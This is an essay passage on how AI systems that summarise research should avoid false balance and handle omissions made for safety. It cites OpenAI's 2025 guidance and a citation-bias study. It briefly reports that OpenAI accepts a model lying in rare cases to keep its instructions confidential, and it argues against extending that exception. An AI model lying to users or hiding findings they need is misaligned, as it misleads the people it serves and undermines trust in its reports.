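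A system could respond to a rule against one-sidedness by giving both sides equal space. An answer that described trials A and D at the same length would suggest that the evidence was evenly split. This false balance can mislead readers as badly as cherry-picking, even when the citations are accurate.

In 2025 OpenAI asked models to divide their attention among views in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support", and not to pretend to be neutral when there is no serious opposing view. For instance, a model asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports should reply "Yes, of course they should!" and not call it a complex question.

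Giving more weight to widely accepted views is good advice as long as acceptance and evidence agree. They didn't in Greenberg's study of β amyloid, where four of the ten papers with original data supported the popular belief and received 94% of the citations. A system that weighted papers by acceptance would have given the critical papers about 6% of the weight, while one that counted each paper equally would have given them 60%. Counting is crude, since one careful study can outweigh several poor ones, but readers would have learned that there was a dispute.

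For factual questions, evidence seems the better guide. If most experts disagree with what the studies appear to show, the answer can mention that too, because experts may know of flaws that don't show up in a simple count of studies. Moral and political questions have no trials to count, so describing the main views fairly may be the best a system can do.

#### The system withholds something for safety

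A search can turn up material that a system shouldn't repeat. Suppose the report of trial J explains how to concentrate the supplement's ingredient into a poison. The answer should leave out the method, and doing so needn't mislead anyone about sleep.

OpenAI's 2025 guidance on conflicting instructions suggests how to handle the gap. In one example, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. OpenAI approves of a reply that admits the model can't use miles and then gives the distance in kilometers. It treats the same distance without the admission as misleading, although the number is correct. By the same reasoning, an answer about trial J could state that it omits a preparation method for safety reasons.

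OpenAI treats confidential instructions differently. A model should normally refuse to discuss them rather than lie, but OpenAI accepts that in rare cases only a lie would protect the secret. Extending that exception to search results would be risky, because a company could label almost any awkward finding confidential. Safety also does not justify hiding that people in trial J slept worse, since readers need this information to protect themselves.

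In a few cases, even mentioning that something was left out could help someone dangerous, by confirming that a public report contains a working recipe. The system could then describe what the answer covers instead of what it omits. For example, it could say "This answer covers only the trials' results on sleep," which is true and doesn't lead the reader to expect more.
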